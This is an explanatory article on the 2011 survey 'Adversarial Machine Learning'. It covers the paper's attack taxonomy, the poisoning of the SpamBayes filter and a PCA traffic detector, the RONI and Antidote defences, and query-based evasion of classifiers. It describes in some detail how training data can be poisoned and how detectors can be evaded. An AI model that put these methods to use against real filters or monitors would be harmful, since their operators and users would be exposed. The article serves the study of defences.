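# "Adversarial Machine Learning" (Huang, Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, 2011)

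## The paper and its classification of attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning programs that face an opponent who wants them to fail. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) surveyed the subject in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, when its standard examples were spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors. They classified attacks along three axes and used these to describe several of their own earlier studies: attacks that corrupted a spam filter and a network monitor through their training data, search methods for finding inputs that evade a trained detector, and a way to publish a learned model without exposing the records it was trained on.

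Ling Huang worked at Intel Labs Berkeley, Anthony D. Joseph and J. D. Tygar at the University of California, Berkeley, Blaine Nelson at the University of Tübingen, and Benjamin Rubinstein at Microsoft Research. The paper expands an invited talk that Tygar gave on SecML, a Berkeley project on secure learning, at the 2010 meeting of AISec, the ACM's workshop on artificial intelligence and security. It appeared at the next meeting, in Chicago on 21 October 2011. Rubinstein (2011), in *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as an invited paper, separate from the seven research papers and three position papers that the programme committee chose from 18 submissions. Most of its experiments and theorems had already been published elsewhere, so it is more a synthesis of a group's work than a report of new findings.

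### Learning from data that an opponent can touch

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Nobody writes its rule by hand. A learning algorithm works the rule out from a training set, a collection of past examples that usually carry the right answers as labels. In the notation of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, and the algorithm searches a family of candidate rules for the rule f that makes this sum smallest:

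Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), taken over all examples i in the training set

The loss ℓ is zero when the rule gives the right label and normally positive when it does not.

A small loss on the training data is useful only if new inputs resemble that data. The assumption that the training data and later inputs come from the same distribution is usually called stationarity. Mail and network traffic drift even without an attack, so operators periodically retrain their classifiers on new data.

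An attacker does more damage than drift because they can write messages unlike anything in the training set. Since new mail is used in the next round of training, they can also write messages for the filter to learn from. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give a toy example in *The security of machine learning*. A spammer plans to advertise with "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both texts use the same nine words, so a filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell them apart. After training on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the advertisement through. Huang and colleagues consider broken stationarity the fundamental weakness of learning algorithms and call coping with it "the crux of the secure learning problem".

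### Who introduced what

The three axes come from an earlier paper, which Barreno and colleagues presented in March 2006 at an ACM security symposium in Taipei. Nelson, Joseph and Tygar co-wrote both papers, while Marco Barreno and Russell Sears co-wrote only the first. Barreno's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), tightened the definitions and added a formal game. A 2010 journal article brought that longer treatment to a wider audience. In it, Barreno and colleagues call the 2006 version preliminary, express the attacker's and defender's aims as costs, and classify the attacks published up to then.

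The 2011 paper adds privacy to the classification as a third kind of security violation, alongside integrity and availability. Huang and colleagues state that the original scheme had not captured it. Barreno and colleagues had remarked in 2006 that knowledge of a classifier's decision boundary might let an adversary infer confidential facts about the training set, but they did not include this in their table.

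Someone who reads only the 2011 paper could easily get this history wrong. Its explanation of the axes follows the 2010 article almost word for word, but its reference list omits that article and includes the 2006 paper.

### The three axes

*Influence* describes what the attacker can do. A causative attack changes the training data and thereby the classifier. An exploratory attack probes the trained classifier or sends it carefully made inputs, without affecting training. Barreno considers causative attacks more fundamental to machine learning, because only a system that learns can pick up a false model from an attacker, while many kinds of systems handle cleverly modified inputs badly.

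*Security violation* is the kind of harm an attack causes. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted as harmless (false negatives). An availability attack causes so many errors, especially false positives (harmless inputs flagged as harmful), that people can no longer use the system. A privacy attack extracts confidential information from the learner.

*Specificity* is how narrowly the attacker chooses targets. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few, such as a single email that the attacker wants to keep from a competitor. An indiscriminate attack can succeed on any input in a broad class. This axis is continuous, but Huang and colleagues divide it in two for convenience.

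In 2010 the scheme had three axes with two options each, which gave eight classes of attack. Adding privacy as a third type of violation brings the nominal count to twelve, although Huang and colleagues never combine privacy with specificity. The table omits specificity, and its cells contain attacks described in the paper.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Red herring attack: put meaningless features into malicious training samples, then leave them out of the real attack | Allergy attack: feed a system that writes blocking rules malicious-looking traffic that resembles legitimate requests, so that it blocks those requests | Manipulate some training records so that the learner reveals something about the others |
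| **Exploratory** | Good-word attack: add words typical of legitimate mail to spam. Mimicry attack: rewrite an intrusion so that it looks like normal activity | No worked example | Probe a released model to infer facts about its training data |

The red herring attack comes from Newsome, Karp and Song, who tried it on Polygraph, a detector that learns signatures of viruses that change their form. Part of Polygraph looks for features that the malicious samples share and requires all of them for a match. If every early sample carries some meaningless feature, the signature will require it, and later copies without the feature go undetected. In a "correlated outlier" attack, the same researchers added features of ordinary traffic to malicious samples, which caused another component of Polygraph to block ordinary traffic.

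Chung and Mok's allergy attack exploits Autograph, a system that first identifies machines that behave as if infected, chiefly by scanning the network, and then derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. The attacker's machine scans the network to attract suspicion, then sends packets modelled on legitimate requests to a particular service. Autograph responds by generating a rule that blocks access to that service.

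A mimicry attack does not require such preparation. Tan and colleagues attacked a detector that inspects system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, through a short window of fixed length. They rewrote two known exploits to achieve the same result with different calls, chosen so that every sequence short enough to fit in the window had already occurred in normal use.

The cell for indiscriminate exploratory attacks on availability was already empty in the 2006 table that introduced the scheme, and the 2011 section on exploratory attacks covers only integrity. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues called exploratory availability attacks on learning components "not common" and suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training will find easier ways. They had to invent examples. In one, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a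 huge campaign, and bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. In another, the attacker sends many images to a filter whose image analysis is slow. Neither attack requires the classifier to make a mistake (the bounced messages really are not spam), so both are poor examples of attacks on learning. In a better example from Barreno's thesis, the attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, and the detector blocks that machine.

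Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues assume that an outside attacker can create malicious inputs but cannot alter benign ones, and they leave insiders to future work. This assumption probably explains much of the gap. A false positive is by definition a benign input, so an attacker who can change neither the classifier nor the benign inputs can cause more false positives only indirectly, for example by framing somebody else's machine.

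### The attack as a game

Huang and colleagues then describe an attack as a game with a fixed order of moves.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses two procedures: A(train) for tampering with the training data, and A(eval) for tampering with the data that the finished classifier will meet.
3. The learner receives the training set D(train), including whatever A(train) did to it, and produces a classifier f = H(D(train)).
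4. The classifier labels a second data set, D(eval), including whatever A(eval) did to it. The score comes from comparing each prediction f(x) with the true label y.

The defender wants an H that leads to good predictions whatever the attacker picks. The defender is at a disadvantage because they choose first and must assume that the attacker has studied their choice. Huang and colleagues justify this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the encryption algorithm.

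The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make in the game. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't use A(train), so f is the classifier the defender would have had anyway. In a causative attack, the attacker also shapes f, indirectly, and may use both procedures together. For example, a red herring attack uses A(train) to plant meaningless features and A(eval) to omit them. The other two axes, security violation and specificity, determine which errors at step 4 the attacker cares about. An integrity attacker looks for false negatives, and an availability attacker also tries to create or exploit false positives. A targeted attacker cares about the predictions for a handful of inputs.

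The 2010 version of the game defines the score more exactly. Barreno and colleagues assign a cost C(x, f(x), y) to every prediction and add up the costs over the evaluation data. For an indiscriminate integrity attack, the simplest cost would be 1 for each malicious input that f labels benign and 0 for everything else. For an attack on a single target, only that input would count. The 2011 game has no cost function, so it cannot represent that blocking a customer order does more harm than blocking a newsletter. The 2010 version also lets the attacker's evaluation procedure depend explicitly on the training data and on f, which covers an attacker who queries the trained classifier before deciding what to send. The steps of the 2011 game omit this dependence, although much of the paper's later discussion of evasion is about such queries.

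The 2011 paper added privacy to the list of violations but did not extend the game to cover it. Step 4 counts wrong predictions, and a privacy attack can succeed while every prediction is right. When Huang and colleagues translate the axes into the game, they mention only integrity and availability. They treat privacy in its own section, with a separate formal definition.

The game as written also runs only once, whereas periodic retraining repeats it. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had worked out how much repetition helps an attacker in one simple case. Their detector accepts every point inside a sphere of fixed radius, centred on the mean of its training data. At each retraining, it adds the points it has accepted to that data and recomputes the mean. The attacker wants the sphere to include a particular point that now lies outside it, which makes this a causative, targeted attack on integrity.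 The best strategy is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the line from its centre to the target, so that the detector accepts them and its centre moves towards the target.

If all the data come from the attacker, shifting the centre by D radii in T rounds (with T larger than D) takes at least this many points:

((T − 1) / (T − D))^(T − 1)

For a shift of three radii in four rounds, the formula gives a minimum of 27 points, which the attacker reaches with running totals of 1, 3, 9 and 27. As the number of rounds grows, the bound falls towards e^(D − 1), about 7.4 for the same shift, so an attacker who takes more rounds needs far fewer points.

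Clean data from before the attack make the attack much harder. With N such points, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) more to shift the detector by D radii, or about 19,000 for three radii when N is 1,000. This protection comes from the weight of old data that the detector never discards. Huang and colleagues point out that the same weight makes the detector increasingly slow to follow legitimate change.

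### Trouble in the definitions

Huang and colleagues define their terms twice, first in a list and then in the paragraphs below it. The definitions in the list date from 2006, those in the paragraphs come from the later texts, and the two sets differ slightly.

The paper describes "exploratory" attacks in two ways. In the list, exploratory attackers use techniques such as probing to discover information about the detector or its training data. In the paragraphs, they send new inputs to the classifier and "possibly observe its decisions". A spammer who pads an advertisement with ordinary prose, mails it to a million people and never checks what happened to it discovers nothing, so this attack fits only the second description. It also counts as exploratory in the game, where the term means only that A(train) plays no part. The broader reading must be right, since much of the paper's section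 on exploratory attacks is about plain evasion.

The addition of privacy made the narrow wording more awkward. In 2006, finding things out about the learner was only a method of attack, but by 2011 it was also classed as a harm on another axis. The definition of "exploratory" had also gained the words "or its training data". Taken literally, a term for the attacker's method now includes one of the attacker's possible goals.

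The list and the paragraphs also differ on "availability". In the list, an attack on availability must cause so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable. The paragraphs mention only benign inputs that the filter wrongly blocks. Suppose an attacker corrupts a spam filter so that it delivers all legitimate mail and nearly all spam. Its owner would have little reason to keep it running, which suggests an attack on availability. But every error is a false negative, so under the paragraphs' definition this is an indiscriminate attack on integrity. Barreno and colleagues had called availability the broader class in 2006. By 2010 the definition had become denial of service, "usually via false positives", which is the most workable version because it names the typical mechanism without requiring it. In practice, the Berkeley group measured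 false positives, and their spam-filter study counts the legitimate messages, or ham, that fail to get through.

The label "integrity" or "availability" describes an attack's immediate effect and can miss its purpose. Huang and colleagues note that a spammer may make a filter block legitimate mail so that the annoyed user switches it off and then receives the spammer's advertisements. This is an availability attack, but it gives the spammer the same benefit as an integrity attack.

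A smaller question is what a targeted attack is specific to. In the 2011 paper, it is aimed at a single input or a small set of inputs. Under the 2006 table, an attack is also targeted if it makes the system unusable for one person or one service, and the forged-sender attack of 2010 is aimed at an inbox rather than a particular message. Whether an attack that blocks all of one employee's mail is targeted or indiscriminate therefore depends on whether one counts people or messages.

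## Two poisoning studies: a spam filter and a network anomaly detector

The Berkeley group tried causative attacks, which work through the training data, on two systems. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to make SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, block legitimate mail. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a monitor for internet backbone traffic so that it missed a later attack. Huang and colleagues summarise both studies and reprint their main graphs. Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives the fullest account and also repeats some of the spam experiments on a larger scale.

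### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits an email into tokens, mostly words, and records which ones occur but not how often. For each word w, it compares how common the word is in spam with how common it is in ham:

P(w) = [N_S(w) / N_S] / [N_S(w) / N_S + N_H(w) / N_H]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain w. P(w) is 0 for a word that appears only in ham and 1 for a word that appears only in spam.

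This ratio is too confident about words with little history. A word that has occurred once, in a spam email, gets a score of exactly 1, and a single score of 1 would decide the verdict whatever else the message contained. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, explains the remedy, which came from Gary Robinson. The filter takes a weighted average of P(w) and a neutral prior x, normally 0.5:

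f(w) = [s · x + N(w) · P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w, and s is the strength of the prior. Peters gives s as 0.45, while Nelson gives a default of 1.

To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It treats the scores as independent pieces of evidence and pools them with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining significance tests:

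S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

Here χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom per token. S is near 1 when the token scores are high. A second quantity, H, uses 1 − f(w) in place of f(w) and is near 1 when the token scores are low. The message's score is (1 + S − H) / 2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on ham nearly as bad as a false positive, since the user must still look for the message.

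Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and s is 0.45. An attacker adds 101 emails that the victim labels as spam, and all of them contain these two words:

| Where the word occurred before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ham emails, no spam | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 ham emails, 250 spam | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Both words start as equally good evidence of ham. For the rare word, the attacker's 101 emails outweigh the two genuine ones, and even 20 attack emails would have raised its score to 0.90. For the common word, 101 more emails barely change the score because 2,750 genuine ones already contain it. The prior doesn't help much because it carries less weight than a single email. The limit of 150 tokens makes things worse because SpamBayes favors tokens with scores further from 0.5, so it picks the poisoned rare word, at 0.98, ahead of the common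 one, at 0.12.

Huang and colleagues point out that word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its popularity rank. This leaves a long tail of rare words, and most emails contain several of them, even though any particular one seldom appears. An attacker who poisons all of these words doesn't have to guess which ones a message will contain. Because SpamBayes scores each word separately, a single attack email can raise the scores of thousands of words at once.

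Peters had encountered a similar problem without an attacker. In an example with 30,000 ham emails and only 100 spam emails, the word "fudge" occurs in 100 ham emails and no spam. Adding one spam email that contains "fudge" raises the word's score from 0.002 to 0.75.

### Dictionary and focused attacks

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would train on every attack email as spam. Careful labelling doesn't protect the filter, because the attack emails really are spam.

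In a dictionary attack, each attack email contains an entire word list. Nelson and colleagues used the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and, separately, the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the mail of the energy company Enron. Adding 101 attack emails with the Usenet list, 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email.

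Nelson's dissertation gives 37% for that attack, 18% for the Aspell version and 19% for a shorter list of the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words. The short Usenet list does as well as the Aspell dictionary, which is four times as long, because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use. A simulated attack with every possible token caused the filter to misclassify 96% of ham.

The 1% figure understates how much text the attack requires, because the attack emails are enormous. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. At 1%, therefore, the attacker had written roughly three quarters of the text in the training set.

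An obvious precaution is to leave very long emails out of training. A limit of 5,000 tokens would exclude fewer than 1% of the ham emails in the collection. Nelson points out that an attacker can split the dictionary across several shorter emails, but at 5,000 words per email, a 90,000-word dictionary takes 18 emails for each original one. The 101 attack emails would become 1,818, or about 15% of the enlarged training set.

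It is unclear whether spammers ever did this on purpose. Nelson reproduces emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which consist of strings of rare words with no advertisement. Nelson suspects that some were attacks, but the emails did not arrive in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial filter. Mason (2008) passed the study on to the SpamBayes mailing list in a message titled *interesting paper*, remarking that a 2004 report had described very similar attacks and that he had not seen spammers use them since.

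A focused attack is aimed at one legitimate email that the victim has not yet received, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of its words, perhaps the names of the competitor's products and staff, and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 randomly chosen ham emails, with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targets, which is 12 emails. Partial guesses work because the guessed words gain far more than the others lose. (The others lose a little because the attack increases the total number of spam emails without increasing the number that contain them.)

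With so few targets, the percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2008 experiment, when the attacker sent 100 emails and had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson later used only targets with more than 100 tokens and fixed the share of words the attacker knew at exactly half. In that experiment, 101 attack emails in an inbox of 10,000 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

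Both attacks make the filter block legitimate email (ham). Huang and colleagues consider attacks unrealistic for this filter if they rely on users labeling spam as ham, although Nelson had tested one a year earlier. In that attack, the spammer sends emails that combine harmless text with their usual headers, hoping the user will keep them as ham. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes failed to label more than 80% of that spammer's later advertisements as spam, compared with about 10% before the attack.

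### Rejecting harmful training messages

The group's main defence for SpamBayes was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email, the defender trains two small filters, one with the email and one without it, and compares their accuracy on a quiz set of emails with known labels. If the email makes the filter substantially less accurate, the defender leaves it out of training. The method needs a stock of older mail that the attacker has not poisoned.

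In the 2008 trial, RONI caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. In Nelson's larger trial, it again caught every dictionary email, but on clean data it rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. The resulting filter recognised 95% of ham, down from 98%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. The defender also has to train several filters for every new email. Nelson adds that RONI may slow learning by rejecting correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam because they look unlike the old kind.

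RONI failed against focused attacks. A focused email damages the filter's classification of one future message, which can't be in the quiz set because it hasn't arrived, whereas a dictionary email damages the classification of all sorts of mail, including the mail in the quiz set. In 2008 RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. In Nelson's later trial it rejected between 7% and 25% of them, depending on how much the attacker knew about the target message. When the attacker knew every word of the target, the filter still labelled it spam or unsure 79% of the time.

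Huang and colleagues report that RONI worked perfectly against dictionary attacks but not that it failed against focused ones. A reader of only this paper could therefore mistake RONI for a general defense against spam filter poisoning, when it stops only the cruder of the two attacks.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's two thresholds after each round of training. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam might still rank above ham even if the old thresholds no longer fit. The filter stopped labelling ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the inbox.

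### Hiding an attack in normal traffic

The second study concerns a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004. It monitors a backbone network for unusual surges, such as a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms its victim with traffic. The test data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs and therefore 144 flows, one for each pair of entry and exit hubs. Every five minutes the detector receives the volume of traffic on each of 54 links. Each link carries many flows at once, so the detector does not measure the flows directly.

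Each set of readings is a point in a space of 54 dimensions. Because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, the points lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this surface. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. For Abilene, four components capture most of the variance, and together they define the "normal subspace". Whatever part of a reading lies outside it is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when

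‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > Q

where x is the reading, c is the average reading, the columns of V are the four components, and Q is a threshold. A denial-of-service attack adds traffic to every link along one route. Normal traffic rarely produces that combination, so most of the surge ends up in the residual.

PCA chooses its directions by variance alone, so an attacker can shift them by adding variance. Before the real attack, the attacker sends uneven amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along the flow the attack will use. This turns the normal subspace towards that flow. If d is the vector that marks the links on the flow, and the columns of V span the normal subspace, an attack of volume δ adds δ(I − VVᵀ)d to the residual. This term shrinks as the subspace turns towards d, so a larger attack can stay below the detection threshold.

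The group compared three kinds of attacker. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random. A locally informed attacker sees the traffic on a single entry link and adds chaff only when that traffic exceeds a threshold, typically its average. The attacker adds more chaff when the excess is larger, which exaggerates existing peaks. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do that, but the case gives an idea of how much harm the method can do.

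In the main test, the group trained the detector on one week of traffic and simulated a denial-of-service attack on every flow in every five-minute interval of the next week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of these attacks. When locally informed chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%, and with globally informed chaff it missed 38%. With 20% chaff, the detector's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms was close to that of random guessing, so moving the alarm threshold could not fix the problem. Keeping more principal components did not help either, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008).

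The surges were artificial and all the same size. The group picked the two weeks because PCA did best on them, so the rise in missed attacks is not the result of testing the detector on a bad week.

### Boiling Frog and the risks of retraining

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the researchers designed a slower attack called Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in gradually heated water. The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after deleting any interval it flagged as abnormal. The attacker starts by adding a little chaff, most of which gets through. The detector then trains on that chaff and tolerates slightly more, so the attacker can add more the next week.

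When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all denial-of-service attacks after three weeks. Poisoning over a single week required an increase of about 18% to have the same effect. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% over three weeks, so the slow attack saves little traffic. Its advantage is that traffic changes little from week to week, and the detector rejected only about 5% of the traffic the attacker added.

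These results come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without poisoning. Nelson argues that steady simulated traffic is the ideal case for the detector, so an attack that works there should work in messier conditions too. This argument is reasonable, but PCA's poor performance on real data also raises doubts about whether an operator could have relied on the detector.

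The sphere-shaped detector that the group analysed in 2006 was hard for an attacker to shift because it kept all its old data. The PCA detector discards everything more than a week old, so older clean data can't counteract the poisoning. Huang and colleagues note that Kloft and Laskov had extended the sphere analysis to more realistic rules for discarding old data, but still regard secure retraining as an open problem.

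SpamBayes users notice spam in their inbox and correct it, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. If they then retrain the filter on the whole folder, the misclassified message becomes a training example of spam.

### Antidote

Antidote, the defence for the network detector, replaces PCA with PCA-Grid, a version by Croux and colleagues that a minority of extreme readings can't easily distort. PCA-Grid looks for directions with a large *median absolute deviation* instead of a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it is 1. If the 5 becomes 100, it is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 43.6. An attacker has to control half the data to move the median absolute deviation as far as they like.

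No efficient method finds the exact best direction under this measure, so PCA-Grid searches for it by testing a range of angles and then a narrower range around the best one. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme residuals than the normal distribution does.

At any level of chaff, Antidote missed about half as many attacks as the original PCA detector. It did slightly worse than PCA on clean traffic, by a margin Nelson calls insignificant, but was ahead with 5% chaff. Where poisoning made the original detector miss 28% of attacks, Antidote still missed about 14%, almost four times the original detector's rate before poisoning.

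Antidote did better against Boiling Frog. With traffic growing by 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of attacks after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than 50%. Faster poisoning worked for a few weeks and then became less effective, because Antidote rejected more and more of the chaff.

However, the group had designed its chaff to fool PCA, which affects the comparison with Antidote. Globally informed chaff was the most effective kind against PCA but the least effective against Antidote, while random chaff worked about as well as before. Nobody had yet designed an attack for Antidote, and Nelson lists the worst case as an open question.

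### What the attackers could change and what they knew

Huang and colleagues use the two studies to distinguish two models of corruption. The spammer fits an *insertion model*, in which the attacker adds a small number of data points and has almost complete freedom over their contents. An email can only mark a word as present, so a single email has little effect on any one common word, but it can affect tens of thousands of words. The network attacker fits an *alteration model*. They can't add data points, because each point is a five-minute interval that also contains everyone else's traffic, but they can change many points by a limited amount. In this study they could add traffic, up to the capacity of the links, but could not delay or remove anyone else's. The spammer's effort is naturally measured by the number of emails and the network attacker's by the volume of traffic, so 1% of the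 emails is not comparable to 10% more traffic.

The game assumes a well-informed attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The assumption held in both studies, since anyone could download the SpamBayes source code, and the PCA method and its features had been published. Huang and colleagues are also wary of relying on secret features, since attackers can often guess or approximate them. Keeping the training data secret is more realistic, though attackers usually know something about it.

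That privacy helps more against some attacks than others. A dictionary attacker only has to know which language the victim reads, and a list of common words makes the attack easier. A focused attacker needs to know something about one specific future email, so keeping that email secret makes the attack harder. In Nelson's later trial, attackers who knew only 10% of the target's words failed 78% of the time, even without RONI. On the network, an attacker who could see a single link caused 28% of attacks to go undetected, compared with 38% for one who knew all the traffic in advance. Hiding the rest of the network's traffic figures would therefore have given the operator little protection.

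## Attacks on a finished classifier: evasion and privacy

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still experiment on the finished classifier. A spammer can open a webmail account, send test messages to it and see which ones the filter blocks. Good-word and mimicry attacks show that disguises can evade detection, but not how many tests it takes to find one or how much less effective the disguise makes the original message. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) turned these two questions into a mathematical problem.

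### The evasion problem

The attacker has a preferred input a, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and the classifier blocks it. They also know of one input that the classifier accepts. They can submit any other input and learn whether the classifier blocks it, but they want to do this as few times as possible. Every input x has a cost that measures how far it departs from a:

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − aᵢ|, taken over all D features

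The weight cᵢ reflects how much the attacker minds changing feature i. A spammer would put a high weight on the product's name and a low one on filler words. The sum of the weighted changes is called a weighted ℓ1 cost.

The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost of any input the classifier accepts. The attacker settles for an accepted input whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times this minimum, so at most 10% above it when ε = 0.1. Huang and colleagues call the search for such an input *near-optimal evasion*.

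Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and block the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker changes the features of a blocked input one at a time to match an accepted input. When the verdict flips, the last feature changed must have affected it. From a point close to the flip, the attacker then measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the verdict, which reveals its weight. The disguise with the smallest penalty to the attacker changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty.

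They also attacked two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. These filters only checked whether a word occurred, so the attack needed a different algorithm. It starts from a legitimate message and makes it more like the spam for as long as the filter accepts it. In theory, the result can change up to twice as many words as necessary. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack on one filter changed 12 words and took about 10,000 test messages. On the other filter, a naive Bayes model, it changed 34 words and took 25,000 messages. Half of these attacks came within about 11% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that affected the filter's decision. These made up 16% of all runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other.

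### The multi-line search

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Suppose the blocked region is convex. Under an ℓ1 cost, the inputs that cost at most r form a "ball" around a with flat sides and corners. With two features it is a diamond. With D features it has 2D corners, each of which differs from a by r/cᵢ, up or down, in a single feature i. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of corners, so if the classifier blocks all the corners, it blocks the whole ball, and the minimal cost must be above r. If it accepts even one corner, the minimal cost is at most r. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D queries to find out whether the minimal cost is above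 r.

The search repeats this test for different values of r:

1. The attacker starts with a lower bound, a cost up to which the classifier blocks everything, and an upper bound, the cost of the accepted input they already know.
2. They set r to the geometric mean of the two bounds (the square root of their product) and query the corners of that ball.
3. If the classifier blocks every corner, r becomes the new lower bound.
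4. If it accepts a corner, r becomes the new upper bound and the attacker skips the remaining corners. They also drop any direction in which the classifier has just blocked a corner, since by convexity it blocks everything between that corner and a.
5. They stop when the upper bound is at most (1 + ε) times the lower one, and use the cheapest accepted input found so far.

Each round replaces the ratio between the bounds with its square root, so the number of rounds is

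L = ⌈log₂( log₂(upper bound / lower bound) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

With 1,000 features, a starting ratio of 1,024 and ε = 0.1, the ratio falls to 32, then 5.7, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and finally 1.06, which is below 1.1. Each of these seven rounds takes at most 2,000 queries, for a total of at most 14,000.

A refinement tests one direction for several steps before checking the others, so the maximum number of queries grows with √L instead of L. The maximum stays the same in this example, but at ε = 0.001 it falls from 26,000 to about 18,000. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than there are features. Here, fewer than 1,000 queries would leave at least one direction untested, and the blocked region could be wide or narrow in that direction without changing any of the answers.

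The attacker doesn't need to map the classifier's boundary. Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers reconstructs it, which is feasible because a flat boundary has only one weight per feature. The boundary of a general convex region can curve differently everywhere, and mapping it can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. The multi-line search leaves most of the boundary unknown. Many classifiers would have produced the same query results, but the input the search finds is near-optimal for all of them.

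### Where the search becomes expensive

The result depends on which region is convex. The sphere-shaped detector and the PCA network detector have convex *accepted* regions, and a ball can overlap such a region even when none of the ball's corners lie inside it. For this case the group used a randomised method in which the attacker samples points from the accepted region, cuts away the part beyond their average as seen from a, and repeats until a sample falls inside the ball or almost nothing is left of the region. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. For the 54 links of the Abilene network, D⁵ is about 460 million, and the detector there took one reading every five minutes.

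It also depends on how the attacker measures cost. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a longer version of the study, considered Euclidean distance, under which the ball is round and has no corners. If the blocked region is convex, any method needs at least this many queries in the worst case:

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

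With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10³⁷⁹. Huang and colleagues state that no efficient method exists wherever their group's methods are inefficient. This claim goes further than the proofs, which leave the question open for a range of accuracies when the distance isn't Euclidean.

### Real attackers

Huang and colleagues list several ways the theory differs from practice. In the theory, the attacker queries points in feature space, but a real spammer can only send emails. Even a spammer who knows how the filter turns an email into features may find it hard to write one with exactly the features they want. Several emails can share the same features, and some combinations of features correspond to no email. The multi-line search makes this worse because the solutions it finds change a single feature by a large amount. That could mean repeating one word hundreds of times if the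 filter counts words, but such a change is meaningless for SpamBayes, where each feature only records whether a word is present.

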